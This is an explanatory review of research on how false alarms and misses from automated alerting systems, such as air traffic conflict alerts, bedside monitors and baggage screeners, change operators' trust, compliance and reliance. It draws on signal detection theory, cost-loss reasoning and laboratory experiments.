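# How false alarms and misses affect operators' trust in AI alerts, and whether explaining the errors restores it

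## Alerts, their two kinds of error, and what trust means

A short-term conflict alert on an air traffic controller's display warns that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other, usually one to two minutes before they would. Many other fields also use automated alerts. Hospital bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range, baggage scanners mark suspicious shapes in a suitcase, and security software flags network traffic that looks like an intrusion. In each case the operator, the person who receives the alerts, has to decide how to respond to a signal that may be wrong. The system may also fail to warn when it should. Researchers who study trust in alerts ask how experiencing both kinds of error changes people's attitude and behaviour towards the system, and whether explaining why the errors happen makes any difference.

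### How a conflict alert works

Controllers have to keep aircraft apart by fixed minimum distances, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) describes the system that alerts them to possible violations. The system takes each aircraft's position and altitude from radar and other tracking equipment, projects its path forward, and checks whether any pair will come closer than the minimum. The simpler versions assume that every aircraft will continue in a straight line. When the system predicts a violation, a red label blinks beside the aircraft on the display, and at some units a sound plays too.

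The American version runs three algorithms side by side, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony to Congress on behalf of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Some predict where the aircraft are going, and others use only their current positions. All three produce the same sound, flashing "CA" and red entry in a list, so the controller has to work out from other information how serious the conflict is.

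This alert is a last-resort safety net for when earlier safeguards have failed, not a tool for planning traffic. By the time it activates, the controller should normally have seen the problem and dealt with it. Guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, therefore state that an air traffic unit must ignore the alert when it calculates how much traffic a controller can handle. When an alert does come, the controller must assess the situation without delay and act if necessary. The controller notices the alert, decides on a remedy and radios an instruction; the crew reads it back and then turns, climbs or descends. IFATCA's *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, cites an American study that put the total time for these steps at 20 seconds or more. An alert that leaves less time than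 that is of little use.

### Four outcomes

A conflict is either coming or not, and the system either alerts or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. Ruskin and Ruskin's *Validation of a new method for designing air traffic control alarms* (2023) describes them using terms from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people and machines pick signals out of noise. The terms in brackets are machine-learning researchers' names for the same outcomes when a classifier sorts cases into "event" and "no event".

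| | The event is real | The event is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The system alerts** | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

How often each error occurs depends partly on the threshold, the amount of evidence the system requires before it gives an alert. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alarms. Similarly, a conflict alert that projects flight paths further ahead gives the controller more time, but it also flags more pairs of aircraft that would have turned away from each other anyway. EUROCONTROL therefore allows units to cap the warning time to limit unwanted alerts. It also warns them not to expect a timely alert for every conflict that matters, because a sudden manoeuvre can bring two aircraft together faster than any projection allows for.

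Unwanted alerts are either false alarms or nuisance alerts, though people who work with them often use one word for both. A false alarm occurs when there is no real event. EUROCONTROL's examples are a radar reflection and a split track, in which the display shows one aircraft as two. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules but does not help the operator. Ruskin and Ruskin describe a common case in which the controller has already spotted a conflict and planned the remedy, but the alert activates because the system has not yet detected any change.

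The line between false and nuisance alerts is less firm than the definitions suggest. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another and the pilot intends to level off safely beneath it. Humm and Abate call the resulting alert a false alarm, since no conflict was coming. Under EUROCONTROL's definition it looks more like a nuisance alert, since the straight-line rule worked as designed. IFATCA also points out that an alert that merely annoys one controller may be a necessary warning for another who had not noticed the problem. Any published rate of false or nuisance alerts therefore depends on where somebody chose to draw the line, and so does the right remedy. Better radar processing removes reflections, but the level-off case requires information about what the pilot intends. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes a 2013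 European system that gets this information by reading the altitude the crew has selected in the cockpit.

Two fractions describe what an alert, or the lack of one, is worth to the person who receives it. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct:

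$$\text{negative predictive value} = \frac{\text{correct silences}}{\text{correct silences} + \text{misses}}$$

Neither is the same as the hit rate, the share of real events that the system catches. The hit rate is useful to a designer with a set of test cases because it starts from the events. An operator starts from the alert and wants to know whether it is true. When real events are rare, most alerts can be false even if the system has an excellent hit rate. Nuisance alerts count as hits by the system's own rules, so a system can have a high positive predictive value even though few of its alerts are worth an interruption. Silences are hard to count outside a laboratory. A conflict alert checks pairs of aircraft continuously, so the number of correct silences in an hour depends on the length of the interval used to count them.

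### Trust, trustworthiness and behaviour

Researchers have used the word "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and the act of depending on someone. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review places this attitude in a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes the intention to use the system or not, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

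Lee and See also sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. A controller learns about performance by hearing a dozen alerts for aircraft on diverging paths. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. The controller learns about process by finding out that the software projects straight lines and doesn't account for a planned level-off. Purpose is why the designers built the system. Explaining a system's errors offers operators information about process, in the hope of repairing the trust that bad performance has damaged.

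Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the system. Engineers can establish it by testing and certification, but Humm and Abate warn that users will not trust a system just because it is close to 100% reliable. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. Besides being well calibrated on average, trust should change by about as much as capability does, which they call resolution, and it should attach to the particular functions and moments in which the system does well or badly, which they call specificity. EUROCONTROL asks for something similar in its training requirements, under which controllers should learn in which situations the conflict alert will be effective and, more importantly, in which it will be less effective. This training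 might benefit controllers even if it lowers their trust in the alert.

Poor calibration does harm by changing how people use automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two main failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, and they identify false alarms as a common cause. They trace many of those alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, the share of monitored situations in which the event is real.

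Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A possible example of the opposite failure, disuse, is an approach control unit described by IFATCA. The unit switches its conflict alert off because technicians cannot adjust the system to the smaller separations legally allowed between the unit's aircraft. It is arguable whether this is disuse in the full sense, because the unit gave up a safety net but had found it a nuisance as configured, and low trust is well calibrated when a system performs poorly.

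### Compliance and reliance

An operator can depend on an alerting system in two ways. Compliance means acting on an alert. Reliance means taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, and so attending to other things. For example, a nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bedside whenever it sounds, and relies on it by staying away because it is quiet.

The distinction came out of a laboratory experiment. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students sort visual signals in a task that resembled controlling a production plant, using a warning indicator that was valid for some students and not for others. The students adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Meyer tentatively suggested from the pattern of responses that trust in a warning system may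 have two dimensions. Meyer's later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, presents compliance and reliance as two forms of response to a warning system. On that reading they are behaviour, and trust is one of many influences on them. Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, including compliance with its alerts, so the word does not always mean the same thing in results from the two traditions.

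### How researchers measure trust

Since trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. The most popular questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. People rate how much they agree with twelve statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Researchers usually treat the answers as one scale from distrust to trust.

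The Trust in Automated Systems Survey has weaker foundations than its popularity suggests. Expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, object that the developers tested single words but published a scale made of statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the scale skews answers towards the positive end. This skew does less harm when an experimenter compares two groups who filled in the same form than when someone reads a single score as proof that operators trust a system.

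Experimenters can instead measure trust through behavior. They count how often an operator's decision agrees with the system's, time the response to an alert, or record how often the operator checks the underlying data before acting on an alert or when there is no alert. These measures avoid the problems of self-report, but all of them also reflect things other than trust. An operator and a system may agree only because both reached the correct answer from the same evidence. Operators may check the data because it is their duty. EUROCONTROL, for example, requires controllers to assess the situation before they do anything else. Operators may also not respond to an alert because they have already acted, which is common with conflict alerts.

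Response times are also hard to interpret as a sign of trust. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. According to NTSB (2026), the conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, and the controller responded about 6 seconds later. Controllers at that tower told investigators that alerts were common and often concerned aircraft that were not in conflict. Wilson (2026), who led the NTSB's group on controller performance, listed desensitisation as a concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Homendy reports that the controller was talking to another helicopter's crew when the alert activated, and that he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan of the traffic. He may therefore not have been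 responding to the alert, and the 6 seconds alone can't establish that he had lost trust in it.

For these reasons, a questionnaire and a behavioural measure can move in different directions in the same experiment without either being faulty. An explanation might raise operators' trust ratings without changing how they respond to alerts, or it might make them respond more readily to true and false alerts alike. The evidence therefore has to establish whether false alarms or misses reduce trust more, and on which measure; whether telling operators why the system errs restores their trust; and whether the system deserves that restored trust.

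## What theory predicts about trust in an imperfect alert

An operator who ignores alerts may have lost trust in a system that deserves it, or may have worked out that the burden of responding outweighs the benefit. To tell these apart, researchers need a standard for how an operator should respond. Signal detection theory provides one when combined with a calculation that weighs the consequences of responding and not responding. A simple model of learning then predicts how far real operators will depart from that standard.

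### Moving the threshold

In signal detection theory, an alerting system reduces its data to a single score for how strong the evidence of an event is. Real events tend to score higher than non-events, but the two ranges overlap. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), which discusses algorithms that pick out dangerous people for watch lists, states that the ranges will overlap however accurate the algorithm is. Some scores will fall on the wrong side of the threshold wherever the designers set it.

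How far apart the two ranges lie is the system's sensitivity. Better radar or a better algorithm raises sensitivity and can reduce false alarms and misses together. Moving the threshold leaves sensitivity where it was and exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the scores for events and non-events follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is the distance between their centres:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

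Here the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that set off an alert, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose a system monitors 10,000 situations, 100 of which contain a real event. With a low threshold, it catches 95% of the events and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its sensitivity (d′) is about 3.3. If the designers raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the hit rate falls to 83% at the same sensitivity.

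| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 83 |
| Misses | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 590 | 182 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 46% |
| Silences that hide a real event | 1 in 1,882 | 1 in 578 |

If 100 of 10,000 cases are real events, an alert with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will, on average, detect 95 events and raise 495 false alarms, because there are so many more non-events than events. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the same reasoning to collision warnings in cars.

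Laboratory studies can obscure how much the share of true alerts depends on how common the events are, because experimenters need plenty of events to fill an hour. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested traffic alerts on student pilots, twelve of them in the first of two experiments. In the main conditions, 46 of every 80 aircraft were on a conflicting path. The alert caught 78% of the conflicts at one threshold and 91% at a lower one, with false-alarm rates of 29% and 47%, so between 72% and 78% of alerts were true. If only 1% of aircraft had been on a conflicting path, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have made 2% to 3% of alerts true.

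Wickens and Colcombe say that designers usually choose a low alert threshold because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. They also cite evidence that well over half of the alerts in some air traffic control systems may be false. Whether that is too many false alerts depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### When ignoring an alert is rational

Let answering an alert cost C, in time, effort or disruption to other work, and let an unanswered real event cost L. An operator who answers pays C whether the alert is true or false. An operator who ignores it pays L if it is true and nothing if it is false, which comes on average to the positive predictive value times L. Answering is therefore the cheaper policy when

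$$\text{positive predictive value} > \frac{C}{L}$$

If C/L is 0.1, the operator in the example should answer every alert from both systems. If it is 0.3, the operator should ignore the alerts from the low-threshold system, of which 16% are true, and answer those from the high-threshold system. If it is 0.5, the operator should ignore the alerts from both.

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule for decades to value weather forecasts. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a condition that amounts to the same thing but shows the effect of the base rate. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, s for the base rate and r for C/L, warnings are better than never acting when

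$$\frac{H}{F} > \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-s}{s}$$

As events become rarer, the last fraction grows, so the system needs a higher ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate for its alerts to be worth answering.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at \$10 pay \$60 to run up the hill, and a wolf that takes three sheep at \$200 each costs them \$600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should call out whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false without the villagers having any reason to stay at home. In the story they give up after two or three. Even if exactly one cry in ten were true, the first two would both be false 81% of the time, so two false alarms are weak evidence that the boy isn't worth answering. (They would be stronger evidence if the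 villagers had caught him lying.)

The rule distinguishes a justified loss of trust from an excessive one. A nurse who assumed that most alarms were true and learns that only 16% are should trust them less, because the lower trust is better calibrated. The loss of trust becomes excessive if the nurse's estimate of the share of true alarms falls below 16%. If C/L is 0.1, the nurse should still answer every alarm, so the loss starts to do harm when the estimate falls below 10% and the nurse stops going. A lower score on a trust questionnaire after a run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

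An operator can also be right to answer every alert and still be right to complain that the threshold is too low. In the example, lowering the threshold adds 408 alerts, of which only 12 (3%) are true, so the extra alerts are worth having only if C/L is below 0.03. An operator whose C/L is 0.1 would be better off without them but can't tell them from the rest, and answering all 590 alerts is still better than ignoring them all. But if C is 1 and L is 10, the total cost of alerts and misses is 640 at the low threshold and 352 at the high one.

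An organisation may have good reason to accept more false alarms than this, because the cost-loss rule minimises average cost and the organisation may care more about avoiding a disastrous month. Stephenson works through an example in which a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and C/L is 0.1. Average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but a rate of 23% best limits unusually large losses.

The rule also assumes that answering prevents the whole loss. If an alert comes so late that answering works only half the time, it has to be true twice as often to justify answering. "Answering" can also mean anything from glancing at the two aircraft, which takes a controller a few seconds, to turning one off its route, which is much more disruptive. A controller may rationally look at every alert and act on very few, so an experimenter who counts only actions will underestimate compliance.

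Roulston and Smith show that a warning threshold that is right for perfectly rational users can be too low for real ones, who may give up on warnings sooner than the rule says they should. They model this by letting compliance rise with the probability the forecaster requires before issuing a warning. In their simplest version, the share of warnings that people act on equals that probability threshold. For users with a very low C/L, the best threshold is then about 58%, although the ordinary rule would put it near zero. Raising the threshold helps most when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms. If they respond only to near-certain warnings, and such warnings are rare, the saving is under 5%. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance curve for illustration and call the real relationship poorly understood, so the 58% is not a guide to setting an actual alert.

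### Why false alarms and misses should have separate effects

The same reasoning applies when the system is silent. An operator should keep checking the raw data if the share of silences during which an event is present exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed event. If a missed event costs 1,000 times as much as a check, the cutoff is 1 in 1,000. In the example, the operator should rely on silence from the low-threshold system, where 1 silence in 1,882 is a miss, but keep checking with the high-threshold system, where 1 silence in 578 is a miss.

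Meyer applied an analysis of this kind to compliance and reliance. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, restates the prediction that compliance should depend only on positive predictive value and reliance only on negative predictive value. An operator who has had many false alarms should become slower to act on alerts but no more suspicious when there is no alert. One who has discovered several misses should watch the raw data more closely but respond to alerts as readily as before.

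*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) predicts what an experiment should show if compliance and reliance are independent. False alarms would make operators respond to alerts more slowly or disregard them. Misses would draw operators' attention away from their other task, so performance on that task would suffer even while the alert was silent. The paper says Meyer had implied this independence without stating it outright. Its own experiment with 32 students went against the idea, since false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

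Lowering the alert threshold makes silence more dependable and alerts less so, so operators should rely more on silence and act less readily on alerts. Wickens and Colcombe point out that the effect on operators' other work is hard to predict, because they can go longer without checking the raw data but more alerts interrupt them.

The prediction holds exactly for predictive values but only approximately for error counts. If the low-threshold system in the example caught 50 events instead of 95, with the same 495 false alarms, its positive predictive value would fall from 16% to 9%. At a C/L of 0.1, the extra misses alone would make a rational operator stop answering alerts. An experiment that adds misses without holding positive predictive value constant could therefore find lower compliance without refuting Meyer. Extra false alarms barely change the negative predictive value when events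 are rare, because they come out of thousands of correct silences.

### Which errors operators get to see

Operators rarely know either predictive value and have to estimate both from experience, in which false alarms are easier to notice than misses. After a false alarm, the operator looks, finds nothing and knows within seconds that the system was wrong. A miss may go unremarked if the controller spots the conflict independently, and if the two aircraft happen to pass safely, nobody may ever learn that there was a conflict to report. In the low-threshold example there are 99 false alarms for every miss, so operators who notice one miss in five will experience 495 false alarms for each miss they know about.

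Operators who stop answering alerts can lose the chance to find out which ones were true, so they may not notice if the system improves. This resembles what machine-learning researchers call the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns that it was wrong. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem for people whom an AI system classes as untrustworthy, who then have less opportunity to prove otherwise. Responding successfully can also make it hard to tell whether an alert was true. For example, once a controller has turned an aircraft away, it is hard to be sure that it would have come too close.

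This imbalance should make operators underestimate misses and rely too much on silence, until a miss has obvious consequences. It may also explain why false alarms affect reliance as well as compliance, if they are the only errors that operators regularly see. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues (2012) gave 60 students feedback after every trial, which made both kinds of error equally visible, and reliance still depended on positive predictive value.

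### Trust as a running count

The cost-loss rule specifies how much an operator should trust an alert but not how trust changes from one experience to the next. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like running counts of good and bad experience. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

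$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each success adds a weight $w^s$ to α, and each failure adds a weight $w^f$ to β. The two weights can differ from each other and from person to person.

A hypothetical operator starts with an α of 10 and a β of 2, so trust is 10/12, or 0.83. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 5 to β. One failure therefore lowers trust to 10/17, or 0.59. One success then raises it to 11/18, or 0.61. The operator needs 25 successes in total after the failure to return to 0.83, at 35/42.

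With more experience behind them, operators react less. If α and β start at 100 and 20, trust is again 0.83, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.80. It still takes 25 successes to make up the loss. This fits a common pattern in the data, in which trust moves about at first and then settles. With a system of constant reliability r, Guo and Yang show that it settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

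The invented operator's trust settles at 0.64 for a system that is right 90% of the time. To keep trust at 0.83, the system would have to be right 96% of the time. If trust here means the operator's estimate of how often the system is right, the estimate is permanently too low. The high cost of some errors doesn't justify the extra weight on failures, because the cost-loss rule already accounts for costs through C/L, and an operator who also builds them into the estimate counts them twice.

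When Guo and Yang fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment, it gave failures more weight than successes for most participants. In the experiment, 39 people each controlled four simulated drones over 100 trials. The drones flagged possible threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and participants rated their trust after each trial. The model's typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models, although it was given the participants' actual ratings for the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. It didn't suit some participants whose trust swung widely throughout, or four who reported almost no trust from start to finish.

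In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 adults completed 40 trials in which they tried to recognise pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

Part of that gap would remain even if the invented operator gave successes and failures equal weights of 1. From 0.83, a success would raise trust to 0.85 and a failure would lower it to 0.77, a change five times as large, because high trust has more room to fall. An unbiased learner would therefore show large drops and small rises with any fairly reliable system. The final ratings are more informative about how heavily people weigh failures. After 40 trials, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%,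 80% and 90% of the time. If those ratings can be read as estimates of reliability, which is debatable, they are somewhat too low. In Guo and Yang's formula, they would correspond to failures weighing roughly 1.4 to 2 times as much as successes, far less than the 5 times in the invented case.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the size of the trust adjustment also depended on whether the aid's recommendation changed the participant's answer. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, and by 3.7 when they kept their own. It rose by 1.9 points when a correct recommendation led them to fix a mistake, but by 1.2 when they had already chosen correctly. If this carries over to alerts, a nuisance alert about a conflict the controller has already spotted would do little to build trust.

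Not everyone loses trust faster than they gain it. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 participants supervise a simulated team of search robots and report each change in their trust. A third lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and 8% showed the reverse. The remaining 59% looked roughly symmetric on the measure that defined the groups, though in the model fitted to that group, trust still responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. The robots never made discrete errors such as false alarms. When they performed poorly, they found survivors more slowly than before, which may provoke a milder reaction.

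### What the counting model leaves out

Guo and Yang list several simplifying assumptions: the system's ability never changes, each task either succeeds or fails, and the operator learns the result at once. The last assumption is reasonable for false alarms but poor for misses. Their data also come from a session of about an hour, whereas a nurse or controller may work with the same alerts for years.

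A more serious problem for alerts is that the model keeps a single count, which treats a false alarm and a miss as the same event. Its predictions therefore depend on what operators regard as an experience. If correct silences count as successes, the low-threshold system in the base-rate example is right in 95% of all situations, and with weights of 1 and 5, trust would settle at 0.79. If operators notice only the alerts, the system is right 16% of the time and trust would settle at 0.04. Keeping separate counts for alerts and silences would make the model consistent with Meyer's distinction, but would require estimating more weights.

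The model also leaves out anything said or displayed after a failure, and in it only a success can raise trust. Yet in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), where 30 participants worked with a robot on construction tasks, an apology with a sad face restored 44% of the trust lost in one failure before the robot succeeded again.

An explanation of why the system errs could reduce the weight the model gives to a failure, because the operator forgives errors with a known cause. Trust would then rise even though the alerts were no more accurate. Alternatively, the explanation could let the operator keep separate counts for different kinds of alert. Suppose that 400 of the 590 alerts in the example concern aircraft about to level off, and that only 4 of those are true, compared with 91 of the other 190. At a C/L of 0.1, an operator who can recognise a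 level-off should ignore the first group, in which 1% of alerts are true, and answer the second, in which 48% are. If the operator knows that level-offs cause false alarms but can't tell which alerts involve one, every alert is still 16% likely to be true, and the operator has no reason to respond differently.

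## Laboratory experiments comparing false alarms with misses

Meyer predicted that false alarms would reduce only compliance (acting on an alert) and misses would reduce only reliance (not checking when there is no alert). To test this, experimenters compare equally unreliable alert systems, some prone to false alarms and others to misses. Participants also do a second task, which suffers whenever they stop to check the raw data. In most of these experiments, false alarms make people slower or less willing to act on alerts, and misses make them keep checking when there is no alert. Researchers still disagree about whether false alarms also reduce reliance, and about which error reduces trust more.

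### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

In an experiment that Dixon and colleagues published in 2007, 32 students at the University of Illinois did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting across the screen. They also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key whenever its value left the permitted range. Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. A quarter of the students had no alert, and a quarter had one that was always right. The rest had an alert that was right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told them in advance whether its errors would be false alarms or misses.

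| | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 80 trials | 40 | 72 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| True alerts that students agreed with | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences that students agreed with | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Average response time after a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
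| Students' sensitivity (d′) in detecting failures | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone alert answered its few alerts as fast as students with the perfect one, but they were more suspicious when it was silent and caught 95% of the failures it missed. False alarms made students about four times as slow to respond to a true alert, and slower even than students with no alert, who took 0.91 seconds. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert still agreed with 93% of true alerts, so Dixon and colleagues infer that they were checking the gauge first. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore mostly a delay. Even so, students detected failures less well with the false-alarm-prone alert than with none.

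The evidence against independence comes from the joystick task. The false-alarm-prone alert never missed, so students using it had no reason to look at the gauge while the alert was silent. Yet in the seconds before any alert, tracking error averaged 243 in that group and 182 in the miss-prone group, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alert and 131 in the group with none. The students seem to have watched the gauge even though they had been told they could rely on the alert's silence. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports the claim that false alarms reduce reliance, but not that they reduce it more than misses do.

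Students who glanced at the gauge before the false-alarm-prone alert sounded may have been preparing for it rather than doubting its silence, since it sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues reply that preparation should have made responses faster, but they were slower. They suggest instead that frequent alerts may be distracting in themselves, or that false alarms may be so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone. Only the last of these explanations involves trust. The groups were also small, with eight students in each before the experimenters excluded one student for very poor tracking.

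Two other experiments found a similar asymmetry. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone with a 60%-reliable alert for system failures. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks, which should have happened only with frequent misses. According to Dixon and colleagues, the experiment had too little statistical power for a firm conclusion. In *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* (2014), misses left compliance unchanged, but false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Participants' own estimates of the system did not show this spillover, so they may have known that they could trust the system when it gave no alert and checked anyway.

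Other experiments have separated the effects of false alarms and misses more clearly. In *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014), 60 younger and 60 older adults drove a simulated combine harvester while an automated aid warned them of obstacles. When most of the aid's errors were false alarms, participants relied too little on its alerts and too much on its silences. When most were misses, they did the reverse. Older adults developed the same pattern but took longer. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that reviews this literature, gives the aid's reliability as 95.4% over 240 events, or about eleven errors. In Schuler's own experiment, with 25 participants in each of five conditions, people also adapted to positive and negative predictive value independently.

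Differences in how often the systems erred may explain some of this disagreement. Dixon and colleagues' alert gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A system that interrupts people that often could disrupt everything else they do, regardless of how much they trust it when it gives no alert. A system that errs eleven times in an hour leaves them free to respond one way to alerts and another way to their absence.

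### How much of the effect runs through trust

None of these results shows that people act differently because they trust the system less. They may have learned a habit or be reacting to the noise. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the errors' effect on behaviour occurs through lower trust.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Handley and colleagues, 2017), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system helped them with a second task. The system was 90% or 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses, and half of the participants worked under higher risk. Participants rated their trust in terms of the system's performance, process and purpose, the three kinds of information Lee and See describe. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not the effect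 of misses on reliance.

Chancey and colleagues argue that trust affects behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and have something to lose by depending on the system. An alert presents such a choice because the operator has to decide whether to act on it. When the system is silent, the operator faces no obvious choice and can gradually start checking more or less often without ever deciding whether to believe the silence.

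*The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, an earlier experiment with 44 participants, found a weaker result. Trust accounted for part of the effect of overall reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but for none of the effect of error type. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) gives the later finding some support, reporting that trust again mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance in an experiment with simulated drones.

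Even with better questionnaires, mediation analysis can't establish that trust changed what people did, because experimenters randomly assign people to an error-prone system but not to a level of trust. Someone who dislikes being interrupted might both ignore alerts and give the system a low trust score, and the analysis would then show an effect of trust that didn't exist. If the finding is sound, though, a trust questionnaire predicts how an operator will respond to the next alert better than it predicts how closely they will watch the screen until then. An intervention that restored trust might also restore compliance without changing people's checking habits.

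### Airport screeners and the cry-wolf effect

Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, but Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners on a simulated X-ray task with support from systems that detect explosives in cabin baggage. They varied the systems' accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true). Screeners complied less when positive predictive value was lower. When the system had a false-alarm rate of 20% and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, cites several earlier experiments with the same relationship between compliance and positive predictive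 value.

The losses on difficult targets matter because screeners need help with those targets. When screeners could find the targets well without support, they were confident and the system added little, but a system with higher sensitivity brought large benefits when they were less able to find them. Screeners have to decide whether to trust the alarm only when they look at the marked bag and see nothing suspicious.

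Under the cost-loss rule, ignoring such alarms at a real airport would be a serious mistake. Searching a bag takes minutes and a missed bomb can kill hundreds of people, so an alarm that is true 30% of the time is well worth answering. In a simulation, however, a missed bomb harms nobody. A participant who just wants to be correct as often as possible should report a target only when it is more likely than not to be there, and an alarm with a predictive value of 0.3 doesn't make it so unless the image adds evidence. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result reflects lost trust and how much reflects a sensible attempt to give as many correct answers as possible. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond whenever the predictive value falls below 0.5.

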